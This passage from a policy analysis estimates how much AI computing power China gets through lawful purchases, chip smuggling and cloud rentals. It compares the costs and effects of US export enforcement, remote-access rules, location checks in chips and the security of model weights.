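The range for lawful purchases is narrow because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. For smuggling and renting, Zakaria ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range many thousands of times, then looked at how the totals spread. A day later ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from the work Chinese AI systems have to do and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement makes the total somewhat more credible, although Corvino calls his method the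 less precise of the two. His estimate gives no way to check how the total divides between routes.

The ranking of sources also depends on how chips are counted. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before April 2025, and Zakaria counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 calculates slowly. But it moves data in and out of memory very quickly, and he thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100, lawful purchases would total about 1.7 million and be the largest source. The table works for officials worried about the training of new models, but it understates Nvidia's legal sales for those worried about how many users or hackers a model can serve.

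### How researchers count smuggled chips

The research organisation Epoch AI studied smuggling in more detail in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end. These shares leave out rented chips.

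Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips from two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence comes from indictments and press investigations and covers chips leaving the lawful supply chain. Resale evidence covers the dealers who sell banned chips inside China, where such sales are legal. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a user, so both kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

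To estimate diversion, the researchers added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the total: the Super Micro indictment, with 141,000, and the gap between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found at its sites, with 111,000. The researchers reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption was that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of diverted chips, partly because studies have found similar rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without the reductions, dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give more than 1.1 million. Epoch's median for diversion is only 530,000, which implies that the reductions cut the starting figure by about half, to some 130,000.

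The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which could plausibly be as low as 10 per cent or as high as 60 or 80 (Epoch gives both upper figures). Smugglers would have moved 1.3 million if 130,000 were a tenth of the real total, and about 217,000 if it were 60 per cent. No evidence about chips shows which rate is closer to the truth.

To estimate resale, Epoch largely followed a method that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist devised at CNAS, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the researchers assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. In proportional terms, the middle of these ranges is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. CNAS's median for that year was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. After adding 2025 and an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, Epoch estimated 700,000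 H100-equivalents.

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range. The lower limits were 180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale, but 290,000 for the combination. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. Epoch also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, which is more confident than is justified by its diversion estimate.

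One new case can change such estimates a lot. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, SemiAnalysis now counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s. That is within Epoch's range but nearly double its median, though SemiAnalysis's count covers almost another year of smuggling. The conversion is rough, since newer chips do more calculation per watt and the 1.5 gigawatts may include power for cooling.

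### What Chinese companies rent

The estimates for renting are even further apart. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The two ends measure different things. The top figure is everything Chinese customers could conceivably rent if nobody else wanted it. King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that cloud companies set aside for leading American developers left 11 million, and further deductions brought it to 9 million.

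The bottom figure adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to that. But journalists probably haven't found every contract, and Zakaria's higher median of about a million includes an allowance for those they missed. He also counts clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so some of what he calls remote access may be chips that a foreign subsidiary owns.

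Singh reports that the Institute for Progress expected renting to supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026, but in Zakaria's table it already supplied more than a third by the end of 2025. Individual contracts are easier to verify. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud company. Each B200 calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so this contract supplied about 37,500 H100-equivalents.

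Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in communicating over long distances, but the chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers in China only have to send instructions and data. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader of Zakaria's article raised, may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

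### The route that policy opened

The American government decides how much computing power China can lawfully buy. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Some orders may be counted more than once because distributors and users both applied. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added nearly twice the computing power that Chinese companies had lawfully bought from abroad until then.

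Hardly any H200s reached China. None had shipped by May, after Beijing told companies to hold back, and by July there had been only "minimal exports", Kessler told Congress (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, the Financial Times reported in August, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026)). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

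China's own restrictions were a bigger obstacle to buying Nvidia's H200 chips than American rules were. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains that each purchase needed approval from China's economic planning agency, which wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. The territory's data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts, less than the 625 or so that Nvidia's reported stock of 500,000 H200s would have needed.

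It is hard to judge how weak a control is when the government licenses some sales, because licensed buyers, unlike smugglers, are using the control as intended. Judged by the cost to buyers, the licensing of H200s was very weak. The US government took a quarter of the value of each sale, and BIS (2026) required exporters to show that Chinese orders would not use up production capacity that American customers needed. By comparison, smuggled servers sold for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Judged by volume, however, the control looks strong, because only a few tens of thousands of chips went through.

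Commerce can close this route without extra agents or engineers by refusing licences. While licences remain available, the success of a crackdown on smuggling or renting depends on the Chinese government keeping its companies from buying more H200s instead. Beijing could allow those purchases within weeks if Nvidia resumed sales.

A few large transactions suggest what computing power has cost through the other routes. The H20 value comes from Epoch and the H20 chip count from Zakaria. Epoch also converted the Financial Times' estimate of smuggling during the H20 ban into a number of chips.

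| Transaction | Value | Chips | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought lawfully, 2024 to April 2025 | $18 billion | 1.5 million | About $82,000 |
| Chips smuggled, April to July 2025 | $1 billion | About 24,000 | About $23,000 |
| Tencent's rental from a Japanese cloud company | $1.2 billion | 15,000 | About $32,000 |

A company that wanted only calculating speed could get it more cheaply from smugglers than by buying Nvidia's legal chips, although H20 buyers were mainly paying for fast memory. Tencent's price includes the building, electricity and staff for the length of the contract. A buyer of smuggled chips has to provide these and can't ask Nvidia for repairs, but keeps the chips. Tencent's contract and smuggled chips may therefore have cost about the same, and if so, neither control was clearly the weaker one in 2025.

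### Did the traffic move?

The dates only partly fit the usual account of displacement. In that account, chips went to China through resellers in third countries after Washington tightened the rules. Also in that account, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought chips for themselves until BIS issued its guidance of May 2026, and the companies then turned to renting.

| Date | What changed | What followed |
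|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricted the A100 and similar chips | Chinese companies bought 237,500 A800s and H800s in a year |
| October 2023 | Washington restricted those too | They bought about 1.5 million H20s, and smuggling grew from 2024 |
| April 2025 | Washington required licences for the H20 | Dealers sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips by July |
| July 2025 | Washington lifted the H20 limits, and Beijing then restricted imports | Demand for smuggled chips seems to have dropped at first |
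| May 2026 | BIS restated that its ban covers foreign subsidiaries | Nobody has published a count of the effect |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted large rentals | Cloud companies delayed or lost $12.6 billion of business, on SemiAnalysis's count |

The first and clearest shift was within lawful trade. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to meet the 2022 rule by slowing the connections between chips, but they calculated about as fast as the models they replaced. Chinese companies bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of the two in a year, compared with about 62,000 of the A100 in the previous two years. The rule caused the switch to the new models, but it can't explain the growth in purchases, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

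The H20 ban is a better test, because a large flow stopped suddenly. The displacement rate is the extra computing power that buyers get by other routes, as a share of what they lose on the closed one, so a rate of one means the ban achieved nothing. H20 sales had come to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so the ban removed about 44,000 a quarter if those sales were spread evenly over five quarters. The smuggled chips that the Financial Times documented over the next three months also came to about 44,000, which looks like complete replacement.

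That comparison has several problems. Epoch estimates that smuggling had already reached around 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter by the end of 2024, and only an increase counts as displacement. The documented $1 billion was a minimum, so the real increase could still have been large. The comparison also gives a different result by value, because the ban stopped about $3.6 billion of H20 sales a quarter and $1 billion is less than a third of that. Finally, 24,000 smuggled chips could not have served nearly as many users as the 300,000 H20s that would normally have arrived in a quarter.

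Better chips also became available at about the same time. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. In proportional terms, more than half of the growth in computing power came from smugglers switching to the more powerful Blackwell models, which they would probably have done without the H20 ban. Epoch's simulation can't test the effect of the ban either, because its researchers assumed that some dealers would sell more during those months.

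Epoch says that lifting the H20 ban seemed to reduce demand for black-market chips, which is the best sign that the ban had pushed buyers towards smugglers. The arrival of Blackwell can't explain a fall in demand. But Beijing soon restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether the smugglers' sales recovered.

Renting fits the sequence less well. TechSpot reports a steady shift to offshore clusters after April 2025, and quotes a Singapore data-centre executive who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. But The Decoder reports that ByteDance had been renting H100 servers in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud since February 2025, two months before the H20 ban and more than a year before the guidance on subsidiaries. Chinese companies had already been unable to buy H100s lawfully for years, so the early rentals were probably a response to the older rules. Carnegie says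 much of the capacity in the region will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Companies with such contracts can't switch every time a rule changes, so renting should respond more slowly than smuggling.

The evidence on subsidiaries is the weakest. Some may have bought chips during the year when it was unclear whether the BIS ban covered them, before BIS issued guidance confirming that it did. Their purchases would be split between the estimates of smuggling and renting, and no published figure would show a drop in them after the guidance.

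The restriction on renting is too new to judge with confidence. At the price of Tencent's contract, $12.6 billion would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents, though some of that business may involve other chips or other customers. Operators have until February to get licences for existing customers, so delayed contracts may go ahead. If they don't, Chinese companies would lose about 270,000 H100-equivalents if they replaced 30 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, but only 39,000 if they replaced 90 per cent.

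Replacing 90 per cent within a year would be difficult. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, so they would have to increase that by nearly three-quarters. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models abroad. That would fit the November rule, which does not restrict small, scattered rentals. Moving training back would also increase demand for chips inside China, which smugglers, licensed sellers and Chinese manufacturers would compete to supply.

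### Do controls build up Chinese chipmakers?

Opponents of tighter controls expect Chinese manufacturers to benefit most in the end. A company such as Huawei needs customers who will put up with immature chips and software while it improves them. Chinese AI developers prefer Nvidia's chips, which are better and already familiar to their engineers. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, these developers have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Each further control adds to a competitor's income, and American companies could lose these customers permanently.

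Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Chinese companies lawfully received about a million Nvidia chips. Two years later, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Jensen Huang. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend now leads Nvidia in China in both sales and market share (DigiTimes (2026)), though that is unsurprising because Nvidia has stopped selling there. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, in The Indian Express, credits American controls with helping Huawei to emerge and reports 5,270 active developers a month on its AI chip platform.

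Export controls on satellites are the usual precedent. In 1998, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress used the annual defence bill to put commercial communications satellites back on the strict licensing list for weapons. European manufacturers designed satellites without American parts so that they could sell them freely and launch them on Chinese rockets. American satellite makers complained for years that they were losing orders, but Congress did not let the president relax the rules until the defence bill for 2013.

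The comparison is a useful warning about how slowly Congress reverses a mistake, but it is less useful for predicting what Chinese chipmakers will do. The European companies could already build satellites as good as the American ones and only had to replace some parts, while Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's and it can't make enough of them.

The number of Ascend chips Huawei makes is uncertain. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 shipped in 2024, far above the reported 200,000, and expected 805,000 in 2025. Zakaria's total of 1.25 million for the two main Ascend models is close to SemiAnalysis's combined 1.31 million for the two years. Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, but didn't say how many chips they contained.

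Huawei planned for 600,000 of the more advanced 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At Zakaria's conversion rate, 600,000 910Cs would supply about 460,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what smugglers moved in 2025. But the plan included dies already in stock (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*), so it overstates how much Huawei's factories can make. Tom's Hardware later reported a target of about 750,000 of a newer model, the 950PR, which it expected to fall short of demand.

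Those who doubt that further controls help Huawei much argue that more customers can't raise its production while it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Every AI chip needs this memory, which is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

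Leaked remarks, if genuine, indicate how short supplies are. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder apparently said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and got 16,000. If a leading Chinese developer could get only 8 per cent of the chips it wanted, closing another foreign route would mostly lengthen the queue for domestic chips.

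That is a good answer for the next two or three years, with two qualifications. First, a small share of Nvidia's output can still be a lot for China. If Nvidia made 15 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 4 per cent of that would be 600,000, close to Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Second, demand can raise output faster than the memory shortage suggests if manufacturers reallocate existing capacity. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, was using relatively little of its capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because smaller phone processors made better business sense. SemiAnalysis warned that this could change quickly, and higher prices for AI chips would be a reason to shift capacity to Ascend.

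Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC also plans to expand capacity on its most advanced processes to 100,000 wafers a month within two years, five times its earlier capacity, and to 500,000 by 2030. Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow by then too. Whether SMIC reaches its targets depends partly on the chipmaking equipment it can buy, which American and allied rules limit separately.

Washington had approved the sale of 879,000 American chips to China in 2026, but Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own chipmakers, according to the Financial Times. Easing the American rules therefore did little to win back customers for Nvidia, which weakens the argument that selling more chips would hold Huawei back. Opponents of controls can reply that the earlier bans convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and they may be right. But reopening sales now would not change that, and Beijing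 could let in just enough H200s to train the next Chinese models while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei.

Training is also where Chinese chips have had the most trouble. Tom's Hardware reports, in an article on the H200, that DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, and that Chinese developers increasingly run finished models on domestic chips but still train the most advanced ones on Nvidia's. Closing a route to Nvidia chips therefore helps Huawei sooner in running models for users than in training them. For training, developers would first turn to smugglers or to whatever chips they could still rent.

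## What each rule recommends for the next dollar

To compare the four options, officials need to know how much computing power passes each control, what an improvement would cost the public, who else would pay, how soon it would work and what could defeat it. The shares in the table are Zakaria's central estimates for the end of 2025, before BIS restricted renting. An asterisk marks a figure assumed for this comparison because no source supplies one.

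| Option | Share of China's computing power on the route | Extra public cost per year | Who pays | Time to effect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export enforcement | 16% (smuggling) | $215 million requested for BIS | Taxpayers | Two to three years for new agents* | Officials who leave cases undecided, or buyers who change routes |
| Remote access | 36% (renting) | $10 million* | Mostly data-centre operators and chip sellers | Since November 2026 for new supplies, February 2027 for existing customers | Chips rented inside the United States, hidden customers, or a court ruling against BIS |
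| Weight security | None, but one theft delivers a whole model | Nothing unless Congress subsidises it | AI developers | One year to complete SL3*, 2028 or 2029 for SL5 | A bribed employee, a forgotten copy, or distillation |
| Controls in chips | 16% (smuggling), through location checks | Up to $15 million | Mostly chipmakers and chip owners | December 2027, then as new chips replace old ones | Chips that never go online, tampering, or a Commerce secretary who prefers audits |

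The $10 million for remote access assumes 40 more BIS staff at $240,000 each, the average the Congressional Budget Office used for the Chip Security Act. None of the four options affects the other 48 per cent of China's computing power, which came from lawful purchases and Chinese factories.

### What $215 million has to achieve

Enforcement is the most expensive option for taxpayers, so it needs the closest check. One test is how many chips a year the extra $215 million must keep from Chinese buyers for the public cost per chip to fall below the market price. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists imply the same price. In one, a company called Aperia allegedly diverted about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. At that price, the extra spending breaks even at $215 million ÷ $25,000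 = 8,600 H100-equivalents a year.

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 189,000 to 1.29 million. BIS would have to stop about 1.8 per cent of the median estimate.

Some buyers would replace the lost chips through other routes. If the displacement rate is d, agents have to stop 8,600 ÷ (1 − d) chips to reduce China's supply by 8,600. The displacement rates below are assumptions.

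| Share replaced by other routes* | H100-equivalents agents must stop | Share of low estimate (189,000) | Share of middle estimate (480,000) | Share of high estimate (1.29 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,600 | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 12,300 | 6.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 17,200 | 9.1% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 86,000 | 46% | 18% | 6.7% |

The request looks easy to justify unless buyers replace nearly everything they lose. It is hardest to justify if displacement is high and there is little smuggling, because agents would then have to stop almost half of a small trade. CNAS (2025) offers some evidence against the low smuggling estimate. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same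 chips.

No study measures how many chips an additional agent stops, but the workload doesn't look unreasonable. According to Roll Call, 290 agents and 23 support staff would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 a post. Each post would have to stop 19 chips a year, fewer than three servers of eight chips, or about 24 servers with 90 per cent displacement. The new staff would have plenty of work. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, written when BIS was smaller, found that the bureau's analysts were already identifying more suspicious companies than its staff could inspect.

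However, agents often learn about a smuggling network after it has delivered its chips. Epoch assumes a fairly high detection rate partly because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, but those chips are already in China. Catching the network reduces smuggling only by what it would have sent later, minus whatever its competitors send instead.

The target also depends on the price per chip. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, because newer chips do more calculation for the money. At that price, BIS would have to stop about 12,100 H100-equivalents a year. At the black-market price, which Epoch says can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, the target would fall to between 4,300 and 5,700.

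Not all the money would go to chip cases. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) sets aside $20 million of the increase for a programme that investigates imports and leads to tariffs. GAO found that BIS used its fiscal 2022 and 2023 increases, which made up about 60 per cent of its funding growth between 2013 and 2024, mainly for controls on Russia and a new office for communications supply chains. Congress could attach conditions to the new money if it wants agents to work on AI chips.

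Market price is only a convenient measure of the value of stopping a smuggled chip. If agents seize servers after the buyer has paid, someone in the smuggling chain loses the full price, but if they scare off a middleman before the sale, the buyer keeps the money and loses only the use of the chips. Keeping a chip out of China may be worth more or less to the United States than either loss.

The same test gives a target of about 600 chips a year for location checks, which would cost $15 million, and 400 for remote-access staff, who would cost $10 million. Almost any chip control can pass this test because one chip costs as much as a car. Nobody has measured how far each option exceeds its target, which officials would need to know to rank them.

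### The weakest control keeps changing

Officials following the weakest-link rule would have changed their target several times in two years. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* predicted that the weakest link would be an exception in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule that let companies in many countries each receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Smugglers could set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. If a shell company cost $5,000 and received its full allowance, evading the control would have added about $3 to the price of each chip.

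BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but by February 2026 renting chips through the cloud looked like the easier way to get access to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called cloud access a path of least resistance. The November rule then restricted renting abroad and formally removed the shell-company exception.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has identified the next weak point. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, he welcomed the November rule but predicted that Chinese companies would move their rented computing from Malaysia to northern Virginia, because the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A tenant there would pay ordinary rent, with no smuggler's premium. The AI OVERWATCH Act may leave the same gap, since Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*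 describes its language on remote access as covering overseas data centres.

McGuire says Commerce already has the authority to close the gap. But WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has power over rented computing even when the chips are abroad, and that power is harder to argue for when a chip stays in Virginia and never crosses a border. A new law such as the Remote Access Security Act would be a safer legal basis. Meanwhile, American operators may have little capacity to spare, and a move to Virginia would at least put the chips within reach of American courts.

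McGuire also expects smugglers to move from Malaysia to places such as Bhutan or Nepal. He wants Washington to at least know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is. The government would then not have to extend controls one country at a time, though smugglers could split large orders among several buyers.

Licensed sales could become the weakest control if Nvidia resumed shipping H200s and Beijing let them in. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it very difficult to verify how buyers use chips inside China, because they can move the chips after import and hide behind shell companies. False identities pose a similar problem for customer checks at foreign data centres.

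Most of these gaps are in the legal rules. Closing them takes lawyers, officials willing to sign the changes and sometimes a vote in Congress, so officials who follow the weakest-link rule often have little use for an extra $10 million. The exception is customer screening, where more investigators could find operators who accept false papers.

Some critics see the sequence as a reason to stop adding controls. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026), Mark Dalton describes the Chip Security Act as a response to the unintended consequences of earlier controls and complains that attaching it to the defence bill has limited debate. He is right that displacement creates demand for new controls. But the buyer's costs can still rise at each step, and his objection would be decisive only if they didn't.

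### Where cost imposition leads instead

Under the cost-imposition rule, officials would also ask how much computing power each route carries. Smuggled servers have been expensive, so smuggling is probably harder for a buyer than renting in Virginia. But smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in 2025, and there is no published estimate of how many chips Chinese companies rent in the United States. If that number is still small, making smuggling more expensive could add more to China's total costs now, even though Virginia is the weaker point.

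The November rental rule makes this more likely. By SemiAnalysis's count of delayed or lost contracts, Chinese companies could lose access to about 390,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers supplied 30 per cent of the replacement, they would handle another 117,000, raising the total about a quarter above Epoch's estimate for 2025. Each dollar spent on making smuggling more expensive would then affect about a quarter more chips, so the rental rule's success would strengthen the case for hiring agents.

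The incentive to smuggle also grows even if policy doesn't change. CNAS (2023) pointed out that BIS had set a fixed performance limit for legal exports to China, while performance per dollar for chips elsewhere was doubling about every two years. The longer the limit stays fixed, the more a buyer gains by breaking it. This favours spending on agents and location checks, which take years to become fully effective, because the smuggling trade they target would be more valuable by then.

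Location checks are the cheaper of the two, but the $15 million price excludes the cost of investigating the sites they flag. If the checks flag 500 suspicious sites a year and each takes one agent three weeks to investigate, the investigations would occupy about 33 agents and cost $16 million. The total cost of the checks would then be about $31 million a year, a seventh of the BIS request. To match their return per dollar, the BIS increase would have to keep seven times as many chips out of China.

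That comparison is least reliable at the start, because the first checks may not begin until December 2027 and most smuggled chips will never respond to them.

Remote access controls have a different advantage under this rule. Operators pay most of the cost, so officials get a large effect from a small staff if only public money is counted. If the controls cost operators and chip sellers $1 billion a year in screening and lost rent, the total would be about 100 times the public cost. The gap will be smaller while operators can easily find other tenants.

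### What published comparisons measured

No published study seems to rank all four options. The most careful comparison covers two of them, both ways to check where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assessed five kinds of location check by whether the result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. Inventory software fell short on security, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, since it runs on servers the customer controls.

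CSET's researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any scenario, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers. So the ranking doesn't depend on the assumptions they varied, though it could depend on ones that every scenario shared. The simulation did not estimate deterrence, and Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

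CSET still recommends using inspectors to follow up leads, and warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It calls the cost of these checks "feasible but non-trivial". Two years earlier, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, IAPS expected a software-only version to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Inspections might not need public money. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes private auditors and estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That is 840 visits a year, nearly half as many as BIS completed for goods of every kind in fiscal 2025, and auditors would have to visit larger sites more often. IAPS puts the cost at $2.5 million, or about $3,000 a visit, which seems low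 for a trained inspector travelling abroad. The cost of auditors would rise with the number of chips, while CSET expects delay checks to scale better.

The claims about BIS funding have weaker support. Dorsey calls it one of the most cost-effective security investments available, because the licence applications BIS processed in fiscal 2023 were worth $220.5 billion, over 1,000 times its budget. But a bureau that approved every application without reading it would have the same ratio. CSIS made a similar claim for an extra $44.6 million a year, which it calculated by adding up the cost of the staff, software and office space that BIS needed. The total shows what the improvement would cost, but not how much smuggling it would prevent.

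A former senior BIS agent named Dunlap also disagrees with the researchers. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), he said that location features would produce many false positives, each of which the bureau would have to investigate. He thought more money for BIS and stronger monitoring of buyers would be more efficient. CSET's comparison with inspections does not settle his objection about staff time, because both methods produce leads that someone has to pursue.

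### Why weights are different from chips

An imperfect control on chips can still do a lot of good, because each chip it stops leaves a developer with less computing power. If agents stop a quarter of the smuggled chips that a developer needs, a training run on the remaining chips takes about a third longer.

Stopping 99 per cent of attempts would nearly end smuggling, but it may not keep a model's weights secret, because a thief needs only one copy. If attackers make 100 independent attempts to steal the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

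This makes the weakest-link rule more useful inside an AI company than across the chip trade. Suppose a thief has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weights by bribing an employee, 5 per cent by hacking a server and 2 per cent by breaking into a building. A thief who knows these chances will try bribery. Halving the chance that bribery succeeds would cut the company's risk to 10 per cent, while completely blocking the other two routes would leave it at 20 per cent.

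Even if three thieves each tried a different method, the company should start with bribery. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 25.5 per cent. Halving the chance that bribery works would lower this to 16.2 per cent, while blocking both other methods would lower it only to 20 per cent. Cost could justify starting elsewhere only if vetting staff were far more expensive than fixing the server.

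A similar argument applies between companies. If several developers have models of about equal ability, a foreign intelligence service can steal from whichever company protects its weights least. A government subsidy for the best-protected developer would then achieve little, so public money should go first to the least protected company that has a leading model. If one model is far ahead of the others, a thief may try to steal it even if it is better protected.

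### Which options compete

The four options take money and staff time from different places.

| Resource | Export enforcement | Remote access | Weight security | Controls in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | Nearly all the cost | A little | Only for subsidies or testing | A little |
| BIS agents | Smuggling cases and site visits | Hidden customers | None | Sites that fail a check |
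| BIS engineers and licensing staff | Technical evidence for cases | Licence applications and monthly reports | None | Writing the rule and judging mechanisms |
| Companies' own money | Customer screening | Screening and lost rent | Nearly all the cost | Engineering, installation and audits |

Weight security hardly competes with the chip controls for government resources, because developers pay for nearly all of it. The government can fund enforcement of the chip controls while developers strengthen their defences. The two would compete more if Congress subsidised weight security, or if both needed the same intelligence officers to study Chinese hackers and smuggling networks.

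The chip controls do compete, mainly for the time of a few hundred people at BIS. Kessler's request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, about $308,000 each. He presents them as support for enforcement, but people with the same skills can also judge applications from data centres and decide whether a location check is reliable. Hiring them may be a better use of the next few million dollars than hiring only agents, provided BIS lets them work across all three controls.

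Congress can also relieve the shortage by having others pay. Private auditors would reduce the number of routine visits. CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers for delay checks, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. According to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, the whistleblower bill would use fines to pay for tips and their review, so it would need no new appropriation. IAPS says one penalty from a case worth over $100 million could have exceeded the bureau's 2025 budget, though BIS would first have to collect it.

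The timing of hiring also matters. An agent who joins in early 2027 and needs two years to become fully effective would be ready in early 2029, about a year after location checks could begin. If Congress waits for the checks to produce leads before it pays for more agents, nobody will be free to follow up those leads until about 2030.
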